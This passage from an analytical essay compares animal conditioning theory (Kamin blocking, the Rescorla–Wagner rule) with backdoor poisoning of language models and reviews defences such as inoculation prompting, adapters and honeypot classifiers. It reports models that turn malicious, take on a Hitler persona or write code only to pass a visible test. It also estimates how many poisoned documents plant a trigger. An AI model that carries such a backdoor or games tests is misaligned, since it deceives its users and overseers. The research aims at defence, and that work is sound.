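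An attacker who poisons text has little opportunity to use one very large example in place of many ordinary ones. The attacker can choose the words in a document but can't make the vector that represents a word a thousand times larger, because the model determines its size. This may be one reason why it takes many poisoned documents to backdoor a language model, when one example is enough in the theorem.

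The proof also covers networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In these networks, each layer reduces the separation between inputs, so two orthogonal inputs have a cosine of about 0.32 after one wide layer with random weights. The proof therefore requires wide layers whose weights stay fairly close to their random starting values, and it doesn't cover the transformers used as language models.

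A model can also be exposed to a single example many times. The proofs cover a linear classifier that has reached its optimum and a ReLU network that trains until it fits the poisoned example. Both can train on that example repeatedly, whereas Miller and Domjan's rats had only one pairing.

A single weight update matches a single trial more closely. Under the delta rule with a step size of 0.01, one update on an input of length r removes a fraction 0.01r² of the error on that input. That is 1% of the error for an input of length 1 and all of it for an input of length 10. Above a length of about 14, the update overshoots so far that the error grows. Large inputs could therefore produce true one-trial learning, but this follows from the delta rule and not from the theorem.

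### Surprising texts

In error-correction theories, a surprising outcome produces more learning than an expected one. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) studied a related effect of surprise in language models in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They trained a model separately on each of 1,320 texts, each containing one of 12 keywords. The text took one of the eight places in a batch for 20 to 40 consecutive batches, so the main experiments involved many exposures.

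After training on a text that associated joy with the colour vermilion, a model also began to describe polluted water and human skin as vermilion. Sun and colleagues measured this spillover by how many times more likely the keyword became in prompts that shared the text's theme but were otherwise unrelated. Of eight properties measured before training, the probability the model assigned to the keyword where it appeared in the text best predicted spillover. Spillover occurred when this probability was below about one in a thousand (10⁻³) and was very small otherwise. The pattern held in three model families.

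The relation also held among texts that shared a keyword. Each keyword appeared in 110 texts tested with the same prompts, so its starting probability in those prompts was the same for all of them. This is evidence against the pattern being an artifact of ratios, which can rise further from a low starting point. An intervention also supports a causal link. The researchers took 48 texts with strong spillover and added intermediate steps that made the keyword less surprising. Spillover fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original texts.

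The size of the prediction error does not explain the threshold. For a keyword with probability p, the error is 1 − p, which is 0.9 when p is 0.1, 0.999 when p is 10⁻³ and 0.99999 when p is 10⁻⁵. The error is almost constant over the range where spillover is strongest. The increase needed to approach a probability of 1 varies far more, from tenfold when p is 0.1 to 100,000-fold when p is 10⁻⁵. Sun and colleagues checked whether larger gains on the text itself went with more spillover. Over the first five updates, this was true in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma, and the researchers say they still do not understand the mechanism.

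Spillover is also different from speed of learning, so these results don't show that a surprising payload needs fewer poisoned examples. They suggest instead that a model might produce an improbable payload more often when the trigger is absent, and an attacker might then need more clean examples to make the payload specific to its trigger. Sun and colleagues' texts had no triggers, so this prediction is untested.

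The researchers also tried presenting a text once every K batches, with K between 1 and 50. The relation between surprise and spillover held at every spacing, and with K at 20 it was already visible after three presentations. This doesn't establish anything close to one-trial learning, because a pattern in probabilities across many texts can appear long before any one model reliably produces a keyword. The text also made up a large share of each batch it appeared in, at one of eight examples, whereas one of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents would make up less than a thousandth of a pretraining batch of 2 million tokens.

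### When a stronger trigger works less well

The Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts that animals learn faster about more salient cues, such as louder tones. If trigger strength in the training examples corresponds to salience, stronger triggers should make better backdoors. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* proves that this prediction fails for a broad family of classifiers when the test-time trigger has a fixed strength. As the training trigger gets stronger, attack success rises to a peak and then falls. An 18-layer image network showed the same pattern when 5% of its training images carried the trigger.

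A version with a single weight shows why. Suppose a classifier learns a weight w for a trigger that has strength s in training, and that the correct output for a poisoned example is 1. Training minimises

f(1 − ws)² + bw²

where f is the poison share and b represents everything that keeps the weight small, such as a penalty on large weights and variation in the clean data. The minimum is at w = fs/(fs² + b). If f and b are both 0.05, this simplifies to s/(s² + 1).

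| Training strength | Weight | Response to a test trigger of strength 0.5 | Response to a test trigger of the training strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.99 |

A weak training trigger produces a small weight because b outweighs it. A very strong one also produces a small weight, because a small weight times a large input already gives the correct output. That weight is too small for a weaker trigger to activate the backdoor at test time. With the logistic loss, which is common in classification, strong triggers make the poisoned examples so easy to classify that they produce almost no error, so learning about the trigger stops early.

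The falling response therefore results from error correction. In the table's last column, where training and test triggers match, a stronger trigger always works better. The animal equivalent of a mismatch would be training a rat with a loud tone and testing it with a faint one. The simple Rescorla–Wagner rule doesn't cover this case because it uses salience only to set the learning rate. The peak also moves towards stronger triggers as the poison share falls, so at very low shares an attacker might never reach it.

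The theory describes the classifier's final weights, not how many exposures it needed to reach them, so it doesn't settle whether networks learn faster about salient triggers. Trigger strength also has no obvious meaning for language models, since a word is either in a text or not. A direct test would rank triggers by how much they stand out, measured by rarity for example, and find how many poisoned examples each one needs.

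### How close backdoors come to one trial

A backdoor that takes 250 documents to form is closer, in number of exposures, to ordinary slow conditioning than to one-trial learning. The mice with 60-second gaps needed 94 pairings, and the last of Harris's rats to start responding took 222 trials to reach 90% of its final response rate. This similarity means little, because the number of poisoned examples needed changes with the learning rate, the payload and the model.

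The number of poisoned documents seems small mainly because the corpus is so large. Unlike a rat that learns a great deal from a single pairing, a language model learns little from each poisoned document, but it retains most of that learning until the next one.

Lelle's larger model came closer to one-trial learning. It partly learned a backdoor from five poisoned examples, but it could have seen each of them several times. If an update counts as a trial, Pythia learned a backdoor nearly as fast as animals learn a taste aversion, since four fully poisoned batches were enough, but each update combined about a thousand poisoned examples.

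Backdoors also lack the selectivity of one-trial learning in rats. Experimenters have trained models to respond to triggers with gibberish, German, wrong labels and unrequested commands, without choosing pairs that a model was especially ready to learn. Most of these backdoors resemble the pairing of a light with illness, which Miller and Domjan's rats did not learn in one trial.

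## Blocking and overshadowing

An animal can experience a cue and an outcome together many times and still learn almost nothing about the cue if something else already predicts the outcome. If networks learn the same way, a few hundred poisoned examples will produce a backdoor only when the model cannot predict the payload without the trigger.

### Kamin's experiment

In *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, Kamin (1967) trained hungry rats to press a bar for food. A noise, a light or both then came on for three minutes and ended with a brief shock. A frightened rat stops pressing, so Kamin measured fear by dividing the number of presses during the cue by the total during the cue and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.5 means that the cue had no effect, and a ratio of 0 means that the rat stopped pressing during the cue.

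Kamin gave the main group 16 trials with the noise, followed by eight with the noise and light together. He then tested this group and three others with the light alone.

| First phase | Second phase | Median ratio for the light |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, 16 trials | Noise and light, 8 trials | 0.45 |
| None | Noise and light, 8 trials | 0.05 |
| Noise and light, 8 trials | Noise, 16 trials | 0.25 |
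| Noise, 24 trials | None | 0.44 |

The first two groups had the same eight pairings of light and shock, but only the second learned to fear the light. The first group responded to the light much like the last group, which had never had a shock after a light. The third group had the same trials as the first in the opposite order and feared the light significantly more, so the total number of shocks can't explain why the first group feared it less.

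The rats trained on the noise noticed the light but didn't come to fear it. Kamin at first suspected that they hadn't noticed it, but when he added the light to the noise, 106 of 153 rats immediately pressed relatively more than they had on the previous trial, and only 17 pressed less.

Raising the shock from 1 to 4 milliamps when the light was introduced removed most of the blocking, and the ratio for the light fell to 0.14. The ratio was 0.36 when the shock was 4 milliamps throughout, so the change in the shock mattered more than its strength. Kamin proposed that an animal learns about a cue only if the outcome surprises it.

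### One error for all the cues

The Rescorla–Wagner rule expresses this surprise as the prediction error that all the cues present share. Suppose the noise and the light are equally salient, with αβ = 0.3 for each and λ = 1. These are the results for Kamin's numbers of trials:

| Training | Noise before the light joins | Error when the light joins | Light after 8 joint trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise first | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
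| No earlier training | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Noise first, then λ rises to 2 | 0.997 | 1.003 | 0.50 |

In the first row, the noise already predicts nearly all of the shock, so almost no error remains and the light can gain little strength. In the last row, the stronger shock creates a new error, and the light gains as much strength as it would have without the earlier training.

The rule also predicts partial blocking. After p trials with the noise alone, the remaining error is (1 − αβ)ᵖ, so the light loses a fraction 1 − (1 − αβ)ᵖ of what it would otherwise gain. With αβ at 0.01, 16 earlier trials would block only 15% of the learning. Kamin likewise found that blocking rose smoothly with earlier training. Many more joint trials did not weaken the blocking.

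Kamin's data fit the rule less well on the first joint trial. In a more sensitive test, Kamin paired the light alone with shock and measured how fast the rats learned. Rats that had experienced the light with the noise learned somewhat faster than rats that had never experienced the light. One joint trial gave them as much advantage as eight, so they had learned a little on the first trial and nothing detectable afterwards. With the values above, the rule predicts a gain of only 0.001 on the first trial. It could predict a larger gain if the light's arrival temporarily weakened the effect of the noise, which would fit the rats' increased pressing on that trial.

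### Overshadowing

Cues can also compete when an animal meets both for the first time. Ivan Pavlov had reported that dogs trained with a strong and a weak cue together often failed to respond to the weak one, an effect called overshadowing. Kamin reproduced it by pairing the light and a quiet noise with shock for eight trials. The rats almost stopped pressing during the light, with a ratio of 0.03, but barely reacted to the noise, with a ratio of 0.42. With a louder noise and 16 trials, rats learned about both cues.

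Kamin suggested that overshadowing is blocking within a single phase of training, in which rats learn about the light first and the light then blocks the noise. The Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts overshadowing without these two steps. If both cues start at zero and always appear together, each gains strength on every trial in proportion to its salience. A cue with a salience of 0.3 ends at 75% of λ and one with a salience of 0.1 ends at 25%, although either would reach λ if trained alone.

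These shares do not depend on the outcome, yet Kamin found no overshadowing with a 4-milliamp shock. The rule could explain this if a quarter of a very large λ is enough to stop a rat from pressing. Schmidt and De Houwer (2019), reviewing earlier work, note that overshadowing can weaken with extended training. This is harder for the rule to explain, because under it the weak cue should keep its small share however long training lasts.

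### Mackintosh's attention theory

Mackintosh's theory, published in 1975, explains blocking by a loss of attention to the redundant cue. Each cue has its own error, so the noise doesn't use up the error available to the light. Instead, the light's associability α changes with experience. Calcagni writes the change as

Δα(light) = γ(|λ − V(noise)| − |λ − V(light)|)

where γ is a positive constant. The first term in the brackets is the size of the error that the noise would leave by itself, and the second is the size of the light's own error. If the noise predicts the shock better than the light does, the first term is smaller and attention to the light falls.

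Fixman and colleagues point out that Mackintosh gave the direction of this change but not its size, so any numbers are illustrative. Suppose the noise has a strength of 0.997, attention to the light (α) starts at 0.3, β and λ are 1, and γ is 0.2. On the first joint trial, the light gains 0.3, the same as if it had appeared alone. Its α then drops to about 0.1, so the second trial adds only 0.07. By the third trial, α would have fallen to its lower limit.

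Mackintosh's theory therefore explains why Kamin's rats learned something on the first joint trial and nothing detectable afterwards. It also explains a result that contradicts the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Under that rule, if part of an expected outcome is missing when a new cue is added, the error is negative, and the new cue should come to predict less of the outcome. Calcagni notes that the omission can instead remove blocking.

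For networks, the two theories differ most in what they predict after blocking. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a blocked cue keeps its salience, so new learning about it proceeds at the normal rate once the competing cue is gone. Under Mackintosh's theory, the animal has learned to ignore the cue, so later learning about it should start slowly. Plain gradient descent resembles the Rescorla–Wagner rule because it has a fixed step size and no separate record of how useful each cue has been. However, changes in a deep network's internal features could act like changes in attention.

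### Fifteen failures to find blocking

Blocking became a standard test for theories of learning, but it is harder to produce than textbooks suggest. *The elusive nature of the blocking effect* (Maes, Boddez and colleagues, 2016) reported 15 experiments on mice and rats, none of which found a statistically significant blocking effect. The experiments used both shock and food, and most of them followed published procedures closely.

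In each experiment, one group learned that cue A predicted the outcome, and the other learned that cue B did. Both groups then had trials with A and a new cue, X, together, so they had equal experience of the outcome before X appeared. Kamin's usual comparison group had no shocks in the first phase, so it could have feared the light more partly because it was less used to shock. The reversed-order group in Kamin's experiment partly addresses this concern, because it had as many shocks as the blocked group.

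The last of the 15 experiments was a preregistered replication of a published study, using 60 rats. It had a more than 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. It found no blocking, but both groups barely responded to X, so there was little learning for blocking to reduce. Across all 15 experiments, the data were about eight times as likely if blocking was absent as if it was present.

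Even so, Maes and colleagues accept that blocking exists. When they added the 11 blocking effects from their own earlier studies, the combined evidence favoured blocking by more than 100 to 1. They concluded that researchers don't know enough about the conditions blocking requires.

Soto replied in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking* that most of the failures were to be expected. In ten of the experiments, A and X were cues to the same sense, such as two sounds. Several newer theories assume that animals tend to treat similar cues presented together as a whole. The animal then applies only part of what it learned about A to A and X together, so the outcome still surprises it. In three other experiments, the animals responded too little to X for blocking to show. That left only two clear failures, both in mice.

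Maes, Krypotos and colleagues answered in *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative* that many published studies had found blocking with cues from the same sense. The theories Soto used also have no rule for predicting when an animal will treat two cues as a whole. Two of the three theories predict that responding will drop when X is added to A, but it did not drop significantly in the five same-sense experiments with training records.

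Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, blames the failures partly on the salience of the cues and the use of one type of control group. *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning* reports no blocking in healthy adults who learned to navigate a virtual maze, and suggests that using only visual landmarks may have contributed.

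Maes and colleagues have the better case that nobody could have predicted their particular failures to find blocking, but Soto's explanation identifies a weak point in the derivation of blocking from the Rescorla–Wagner rule. The rule assumes that the prediction from two cues is the sum of their separate predictions, so it overestimates blocking when a learner treats the combination as something new. A network with many layers can also develop features that respond to combinations, so the rule may also overestimate blocking in backdoors.

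Researchers also disagree about whether a blocked cue leaves a hidden memory. Kamin found that rats still didn't fear the light after they had stopped fearing the noise, which suggests that they had learned little about the light. But *Analysis of Mutants Suggests Kamin Blocking in C. elegans*, a study of microscopic worms, attributes blocking to the worms storing the association but failing to recall it. If a network behaved like these worms, a trigger that failed in testing could still start to work later.

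### Blocking within a prompt

Some language models contain a component that follows the Rescorla–Wagner rule exactly. In a language model, attention lets each token use information from earlier tokens. In linear attention, the model keeps a running memory, and each token writes two vectors to it, a key and a value. A later token can retrieve the value with a similar key.

Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, compares different ways of writing to this memory with theories of animal learning. Plain linear attention adds every new pair in full, regardless of what the memory already holds. An alternative called DeltaNet uses the delta rule:

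new memory = old memory + rate × key × (value − value already predicted)

If the key is the cue, the value is the outcome and the memory holds the associative strengths, this is the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Qiao proves that its blocking index, the fraction of learning about the new cue that earlier training prevents, is exactly

1 − (1 − α)ᵖ

where α is the writing rate and p is the number of earlier pairings. With eight earlier pairings, the index is 0.57 when α is 0.1 and 0.94 when α is 0.3. It does not depend on the number of joint trials.

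The index is zero under plain linear attention because the rule has no error term, so each joint trial adds the same amount to the new cue whether or not the other cue already predicts the outcome. Softmax attention, the standard kind, has no exact counterpart among the learning theories, but it also produced no blocking in Qiao's simulation.

The formula assumes that the key for two cues together is the sum of their separate keys. When Qiao rescaled the combined key to the length of a single cue's key, blocking under the delta rule fell from 0.94 to 0.67. Soto's argument about animals depends on a similar point, that blocking weakens when the learner doesn't represent the pair as the sum of its parts.

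These results follow from the equations, so Qiao also trained small models with one or two layers. Qiao trained them to match random cues and outcomes within a prompt, and used blocking experiments only for testing. Qiao measured blocking in two ways. The first compared the direction of the model's output with that of the expected outcome. The second, a summation test, presented the new cue alongside another cue that predicted a different outcome and measured how much the new cue changed the response.

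| Type of attention, one-layer models | Blocking by direction of output | Blocking in the summation test |
|---|---|---|
| Delta rule | 0.084 | 0.103 |
| Plain linear | 0.002 | 0.017 |
| Softmax | Not reported | 0.014 |

The delta-rule models showed more blocking on both measures, as the equations predict, but the effect was far below 0.94. It can't be compared directly with that figure, because the direction of an output doesn't measure the strength of the association behind it. Two-layer models gave the same ordering, though one of the three delta-rule runs accounted for much of the average on the direction measure. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that the difference exists than of how large it is.

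In Qiao's simulations, a cue three times as salient as another also produced about three times the response, with or without an error term. Qiao calls this overshadowing, but animal researchers usually test for overshadowing by comparing the weak cue with the same cue trained alone. Under plain linear attention, a model would learn as much about the weak cue with the stronger cue present as without it, so by that test there would be no overshadowing.

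Qiao stresses that the correspondence covers only fast learning within a prompt, not the slow training of a model's weights, where backdoors form. We therefore can't tell from the type of attention whether a backdoor can be blocked. A model with softmax attention might show blocking in training even if it shows none within a prompt, because gradient descent corrects errors whatever kind of attention the model has.

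### Competition for the gradient

A linear network trained on squared error shows blocking in its weights because the delta rule matches the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Language models instead learn to assign probabilities, but their features compete in much the same way. If a model already gives the correct token a probability of 0.99, the error at the output is only 0.01, so every feature that could have helped predict the token receives a correspondingly small gradient.

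When a neural network learns one feature quickly, that feature reduces the error before the network has learned much about slower ones, leaving little error to drive further learning about them. Machine-learning researchers call this gradient starvation, and Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues analysed it in 2020. It resembles overshadowing more than blocking, since the features compete from the start. It is one explanation for shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an easy but unreliable feature, for example by recognising cows from the grass around them.

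We can estimate how much this would matter for a trigger by extending the earlier log-odds example, in which the payload starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Every feature in a poisoned example now gains as the trigger alone did before. We assume that clean data don't interfere and that the experimenter tests the trigger alone after 250 poisoned examples.

| What else predicts the payload in the poisoned examples | Probability of the payload with the trigger alone |
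|---|---|
| Nothing | 94% |
| An equally salient feature, also new | 17% |
| A feature that already gives the payload a 99% probability | 0.12% |

The poison count is the same in every row. In the second row, the two features together would still produce the payload about 98% of the time, so an experimenter who only tested them together wouldn't notice that each is weak alone. In the third row, the trigger has gained almost no association with the payload. These figures come from a simple equation and are not measurements of a language model.

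The optimiser Adam could weaken blocking on weights that only the trigger uses. Because Adam cancels out the size of their gradients, an error of 0.01 could move these weights almost as far as an error of 1, and blocking would largely disappear. But the Pythia spacing results suggest that most of the weights involved are also used for clean text, so some blocking should remain.

In some backdoor attacks on image classifiers, the poisoned images keep their correct labels, so their ordinary features already predict the label that the attacker wants to attach to the trigger. In 2019, Alexander Turner, Dimitris Tsipras and Aleksander Madry found that networks learned such triggers poorly when the images were easy to classify and much better when they were hard, as we would expect if features compete. But the networks learned the trigger and the ordinary features in the same training run, so the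 result doesn't isolate the effect of earlier learning.

### What competition predicts for a backdoor

Suppose the sailing club's model already rhymes whenever a request asks for a poem, and all 200 of the prankster's documents mention a lighthouse and ask for a poem. The word "poem" already predicts the rhyme, so the model should learn little about "lighthouse". It would write in prose if later asked for an ordinary report that mentions a lighthouse. If the prankster's documents had asked for ordinary reports instead, "lighthouse" would have been the only predictor of rhyme, and the model should have learned about it fully.

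Most of the poisoning experiments resemble the second case. Nothing in an ordinary request predicts gibberish, a switch to German or an unrequested command, so the trigger has little competition. The published thresholds therefore come from conditions that favour the attacker, and a partly redundant trigger should need more poisoned examples. A defender might create such redundancy by first teaching the model another predictor of the payload.

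A long payload could also compete with its own trigger. A language model predicts each token from all the text before it, including earlier parts of the payload. After a few words of German, a pretrained model gives more German a high probability whether or not the trigger is present. The later words then produce little error about which language to use, so the model should learn little about the trigger from them. If so, the number of poisoned documents should matter more than the length of each payload. Souly and colleagues did not compare the two.

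When several triggers have the same payload, the prediction depends on whether they appear together. Two equally salient triggers that always appear in the same documents should each end with half the maximum associative strength. If each has its own documents, they don't share a prediction error, and both should reach full strength. An experimenter could test this by keeping the number of documents per trigger the same in both arrangements and measuring the attack success rate for each trigger alone.

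None of the poisoning studies discussed so far ran that comparison or reproduced Kamin's two phases. A direct test of blocking could copy Maes and colleagues' design. One model would first learn that feature A predicts the payload, and another would learn the same about feature B. Both would then train on identical poisoned examples containing A and a new trigger. If the first model needed more of these examples than the second before the trigger worked alone, its earlier learning about A would have blocked the trigger. Both models could then train on the trigger without A. If the first model learned more slowly, even after allowing for its weaker start, the result would favour Mackintosh's theory over the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

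## Training defences based on blocking

Several methods for keeping unwanted behaviour out of a model resemble Kamin's experiment, in which rats that already expected a shock after a noise learned almost nothing about a light added to the noise. During training, the defender adds something that already predicts the payload. This leaves little prediction error, so the model learns little about the trigger. The defender removes the addition when training ends.

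For example, the sailing club could put "answer in rhyme" in front of the prankster's lighthouse requests during training and leave it out afterwards. The instruction should then block learning about lighthouses, as the word "poem" did in the earlier example. In practice, the club wouldn't know which documents the prankster had altered or that the payload was rhyme. These methods resemble blocking but were not derived from conditioning theory.

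### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

In October 2025, two teams published the same method, inoculation prompting, in papers of that name (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025; Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025). The developer fine-tunes the model as usual, but with an instruction in the training prompts to produce the unwanted behaviour, and leaves that instruction out when the model is in use. Tan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-4.1 on maths answers in Spanish, written in capitals, with an instruction to speak Spanish. The model later answered other questions in English, but still often in capitals.

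Tan and colleagues also tested the method on a backdoor. They trained a model on 6,000 requests with a trigger, answered with insecure code, and 6,000 without it, answered with secure code. When the trigger was present, the model gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behaviour leads to broad bad behaviour. The researchers then repeated the training with an added instruction. The trigger became largely ineffective when the instruction described malice in response to "an unusual token", and also when it mentioned only some unusual behaviour in response to an unusual token. The defender therefore didn't need to know the trigger, the payload or which examples were poisoned, but did need to suspect a backdoor.

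A plain instruction to be malicious worked much less well, although it almost eliminated emergent misalignment in datasets without a backdoor. Error correction could explain this, though nobody has tested that explanation. The plain instruction also appears with the clean examples, which contain secure code, so training weakens its link with the payload and leaves the trigger as the better predictor. An instruction that mentions a trigger predicts the payload only when the trigger is present, so the clean examples don't weaken its link with the payload.

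Wichers and colleagues describe the mechanism with a formula much like the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Let T be how strongly a model shows a trait. Then

change in T without the instruction = k(T* − T with the instruction before training)

where T* is the level of the trait that the training data reward, and k is the fraction of the change that carries over when the instruction is absent. The bracket is a prediction error, though it covers a whole training run and not a single trial. In a test on GPT-4.1 mini with eight traits, k was usually close to 1. In one case the instruction drew out more of a trait than the data rewarded, and training then reduced the trait, as a negative error should. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) reaches a similar result from probability theory, in which the instruction "explains away" the behaviour and the model learns only from what is left.

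If the instruction absorbs error, instructions that produce more of the unwanted behaviour before training should protect better against it. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how much of the behaviour an instruction produced and how well it protected, across four settings. But in one base model, Qwen 2, the instructions protected against the unwanted behaviour (code written only to pass a visible test) even though none of them produced it before training. Unrelated instructions protected much less, so the content mattered. A simple error-absorbing account does not easily explain this result, although an instruction might raise the probability of the behaviour too little to show up in sampled answers.

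The closest match to Kamin's two phases is a small experiment by Tan and colleagues. They first taught a model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob", and then trained it on capitalised Spanish answers with "You are Bob" in the prompt. The name reduced the learning of Spanish about as much as an explicit instruction did, but only after the first phase. A second name, which the model had learned to associate with capitals, had a weaker effect. This is good evidence that an earlier association can block later learning in a model's weights, but the experiment blocked a change in the model's default behaviour, not learning about a trigger.

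### When the absorber becomes a trigger

A model could also learn the unwanted behaviour in full but show it only when the instruction is present. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that a behaviour can become linked to a fixed training prompt in this way even when the prompt is arbitrary. Rewording the instruction from one example to the next weakened the link and restored desired behaviour, but it also brought back some of the unwanted behaviour. They could not determine how much of inoculation's benefit comes from this effect, which seems to vary strongly between setups.

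Restoring the instruction after training helps separate the two explanations. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) did this with a backdoor in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 poisoned ones, which gave it the persona of Adolf Hitler when a request had a distinctive format. Without inoculation, the models identified as Hitler in 31% of responses to triggered requests. The researchers then inoculated ten models by training them with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Seven of the ten identified as Hitler at most 1% of the time when tested without the instruction. With the instruction restored, the rate was nearly 100% in the nine models where inoculation had worked.

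An instruction this general could hardly have predicted this particular persona, so the models must have learned the persona from the poisoned examples and associated it with both the instruction and the format. Other instructions also brought the persona back, including a request to be funny in role play and even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters, though the rates varied widely between models. A different inoculation instruction worked better, and only prompts very close to it restored the persona.

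Later work found the same weakness elsewhere. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), negating the training instruction often still produced the unwanted behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts most likely to bring a behaviour back put the model in an internal state similar to the one in training. The second finding is correlational and covers two behaviours.

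This explanation doesn't fit all the evidence. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a strong inoculation instruction cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models and did better than placebo instructions. Some of the protection remained when the instruction was present at test time, which wouldn't happen if the model had only tied the behaviour to the instruction.

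Prediction error also seems to affect how much hidden behaviour remains. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers, with an instruction that asked for them. When the instruction was later restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned responses about 12% of the time if it had written the training answers itself, and 22% if another model had written them. Self-written answers did not have this advantage in every model. But when they trained two other models on five grades of data, the hidden behaviour grew stronger as the training answers became less probable.

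The Rescorla–Wagner rule allows for both effects. An instruction that predicts the payload reduces the prediction error, and any error that remains strengthens every cue present, including the instruction. Kamin's rats still feared the noise, which was the blocking cue. Blocking is therefore a safe defence only if nobody can present the blocking cue after training.

### Absorbers that users cannot type

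In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced preventative steering, which puts the absorber inside the model. The developer first finds a persona vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). As *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) describes it, the developer then adds a multiple of this vector to the model's activity throughout fine-tuning. Because the vector already shifts the model towards the trait, the training data should push the model's weights less in that direction. The developer stops adding the vector at deployment. Wichers and colleagues' formula also applies to this method, with the vector replacing the instruction.

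Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, compared preventative steering with inoculation prompting and a new method that matches Kamin's procedure more closely:

1. The developer trains an adapter, a small set of added weights, on examples of the unwanted trait alone.
2. The developer freezes this adapter and trains a second one on data that contain both the unwanted trait and a useful skill.
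3. The developer discards the first adapter and deploys the model with the second.

These steps correspond to training with the noise, training with noise and light together, and testing with the light alone. The main difference is that the frozen adapter can't gain strength in the second phase.

The measurements suggest that the first adapter protects the model by absorbing error. Attaching it lowered the loss at the start of the second phase. A random adapter of the same size gave no protection, and one trained on an unrelated trait gave much less than the first adapter did. The method also worked for behaviours that no instruction could produce, such as writing in a cipher the model didn't know. Inoculation prompting did poorly on these behaviours, while preventative steering succeeded in two of three setups.

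In three setups where inoculation prompting had created unintended triggers, the basic adapter method created none that Riché and colleagues could find. They consider an automated search for further triggers weak evidence. Across nine setups, the basic method strongly suppressed unwanted traits but retained less of the useful skill than inoculation prompting or preventative steering. The confidence intervals were too wide to show how much better it was overall. The researchers did not test any of the methods on a deliberately planted backdoor. The developer also still has to know which trait to train into the first adapter.

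### Small models that learn the trigger first

Two defences from 2023 avoid that requirement by letting a small model find the trigger. A classifier can often learn "this odd word means positive" more easily than what a film review means, and both defences rely on this difference.

In *Setting the Trap*, Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) attached a one-layer classifier, the honeypot, to the lowest layer of a pretrained language model. That layer carries information about words and phrases but little about meaning, so the honeypot learned triggers quickly and the main task hardly at all. For each training example, the method divides the honeypot's loss by the main classifier's recent average loss. If the ratio falls below a threshold, the main classifier does not train on that example. After training, the developer removes the honeypot.

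The method sets the main classifier's learning rate to zero on suspicious examples, which is closer to filtering the data. It isn't blocking in the Rescorla–Wagner sense, because the two classifiers don't share an error.

A product of experts, by contrast, does share the error. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, adapted it from research on stopping models from relying on misleading shortcuts. A small model and a main model train together, and their combined prediction is

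softmax(log p + β log b)

where p and b are the main and small models' probabilities for each label, β sets the small model's influence, and softmax rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Differentiating the loss shows that the main model's score for each label changes in proportion to the target minus the combined probability. This is the Rescorla–Wagner error, with the two predictions added as logarithms. Suppose there are two labels, and the main model gives the attacker's label 50% while the small model gives it 95%. With β = 1, the combined probability is 95%, so the main model's error falls from 0.5 to 0.05. After training, only the main model remains.

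Both teams tested their defences on film reviews, with a wrong label as the payload:

| Defence | Type of trigger | Attack success, undefended → defended | Clean accuracy, undefended → defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Word | 100% → 7% | 94.6% → 93.7% |
| Honeypot | Sentence | 100% → 8% | 94.4% → 92.4% |
| Honeypot | Writing style | 100% → 21% | 93.9% → 93.2% |
| Honeypot | Syntax | 100% → 23% | 94.5% → 93.3% |
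| Product of experts | Word | 98% → 10% | 90.9% → 90.6% |
| Product of experts | Sentence | 100% → 18% | 91.3% → 90.8% |
| Product of experts | Syntax | 96% → 29% | 89.7% → 89.5% |

Some of the remaining attack success is ordinary error. A model that Liu and colleagues trained without poison still gave the attacker's label to 11% of inputs with word triggers, 22% with sentence triggers and 25% with syntax triggers. The product of experts therefore brought attack success close to the clean model's level.

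Both defences depend on the trigger being easier to learn than the task. When Tang and colleagues moved the honeypot from the bottom layers to the fourth layer or above, attack success rose. These experiments also used classifiers, so they don't show whether a small model could learn a long written payload.

### What a weak absorber lets through

An absorber that only partly predicts the payload leaves some error from which the model can still learn the trigger. In the earlier log-odds example, the payload starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Suppose a fixed absorber raises that probability during training and the defender then removes the absorber. The last two columns give the probability of the payload when the trigger later appears alone.

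| Probability of the payload with the absorber alone | After 250 poisoned examples | After 2,500 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (no absorber) | 94% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 15% | 69% |
| 50% | 2.2% | 20% |
| 90% | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| 99% | 0.12% | 0.35% |

With 250 poisoned examples, even a 50% absorber almost prevents the backdoor. With 2,500, the backdoor works one time in five, because the error gets smaller but never reaches zero. The linear Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts stronger protection, since a fixed absorber of strength A limits the trigger's strength to λ − A however many poisoned examples there are.

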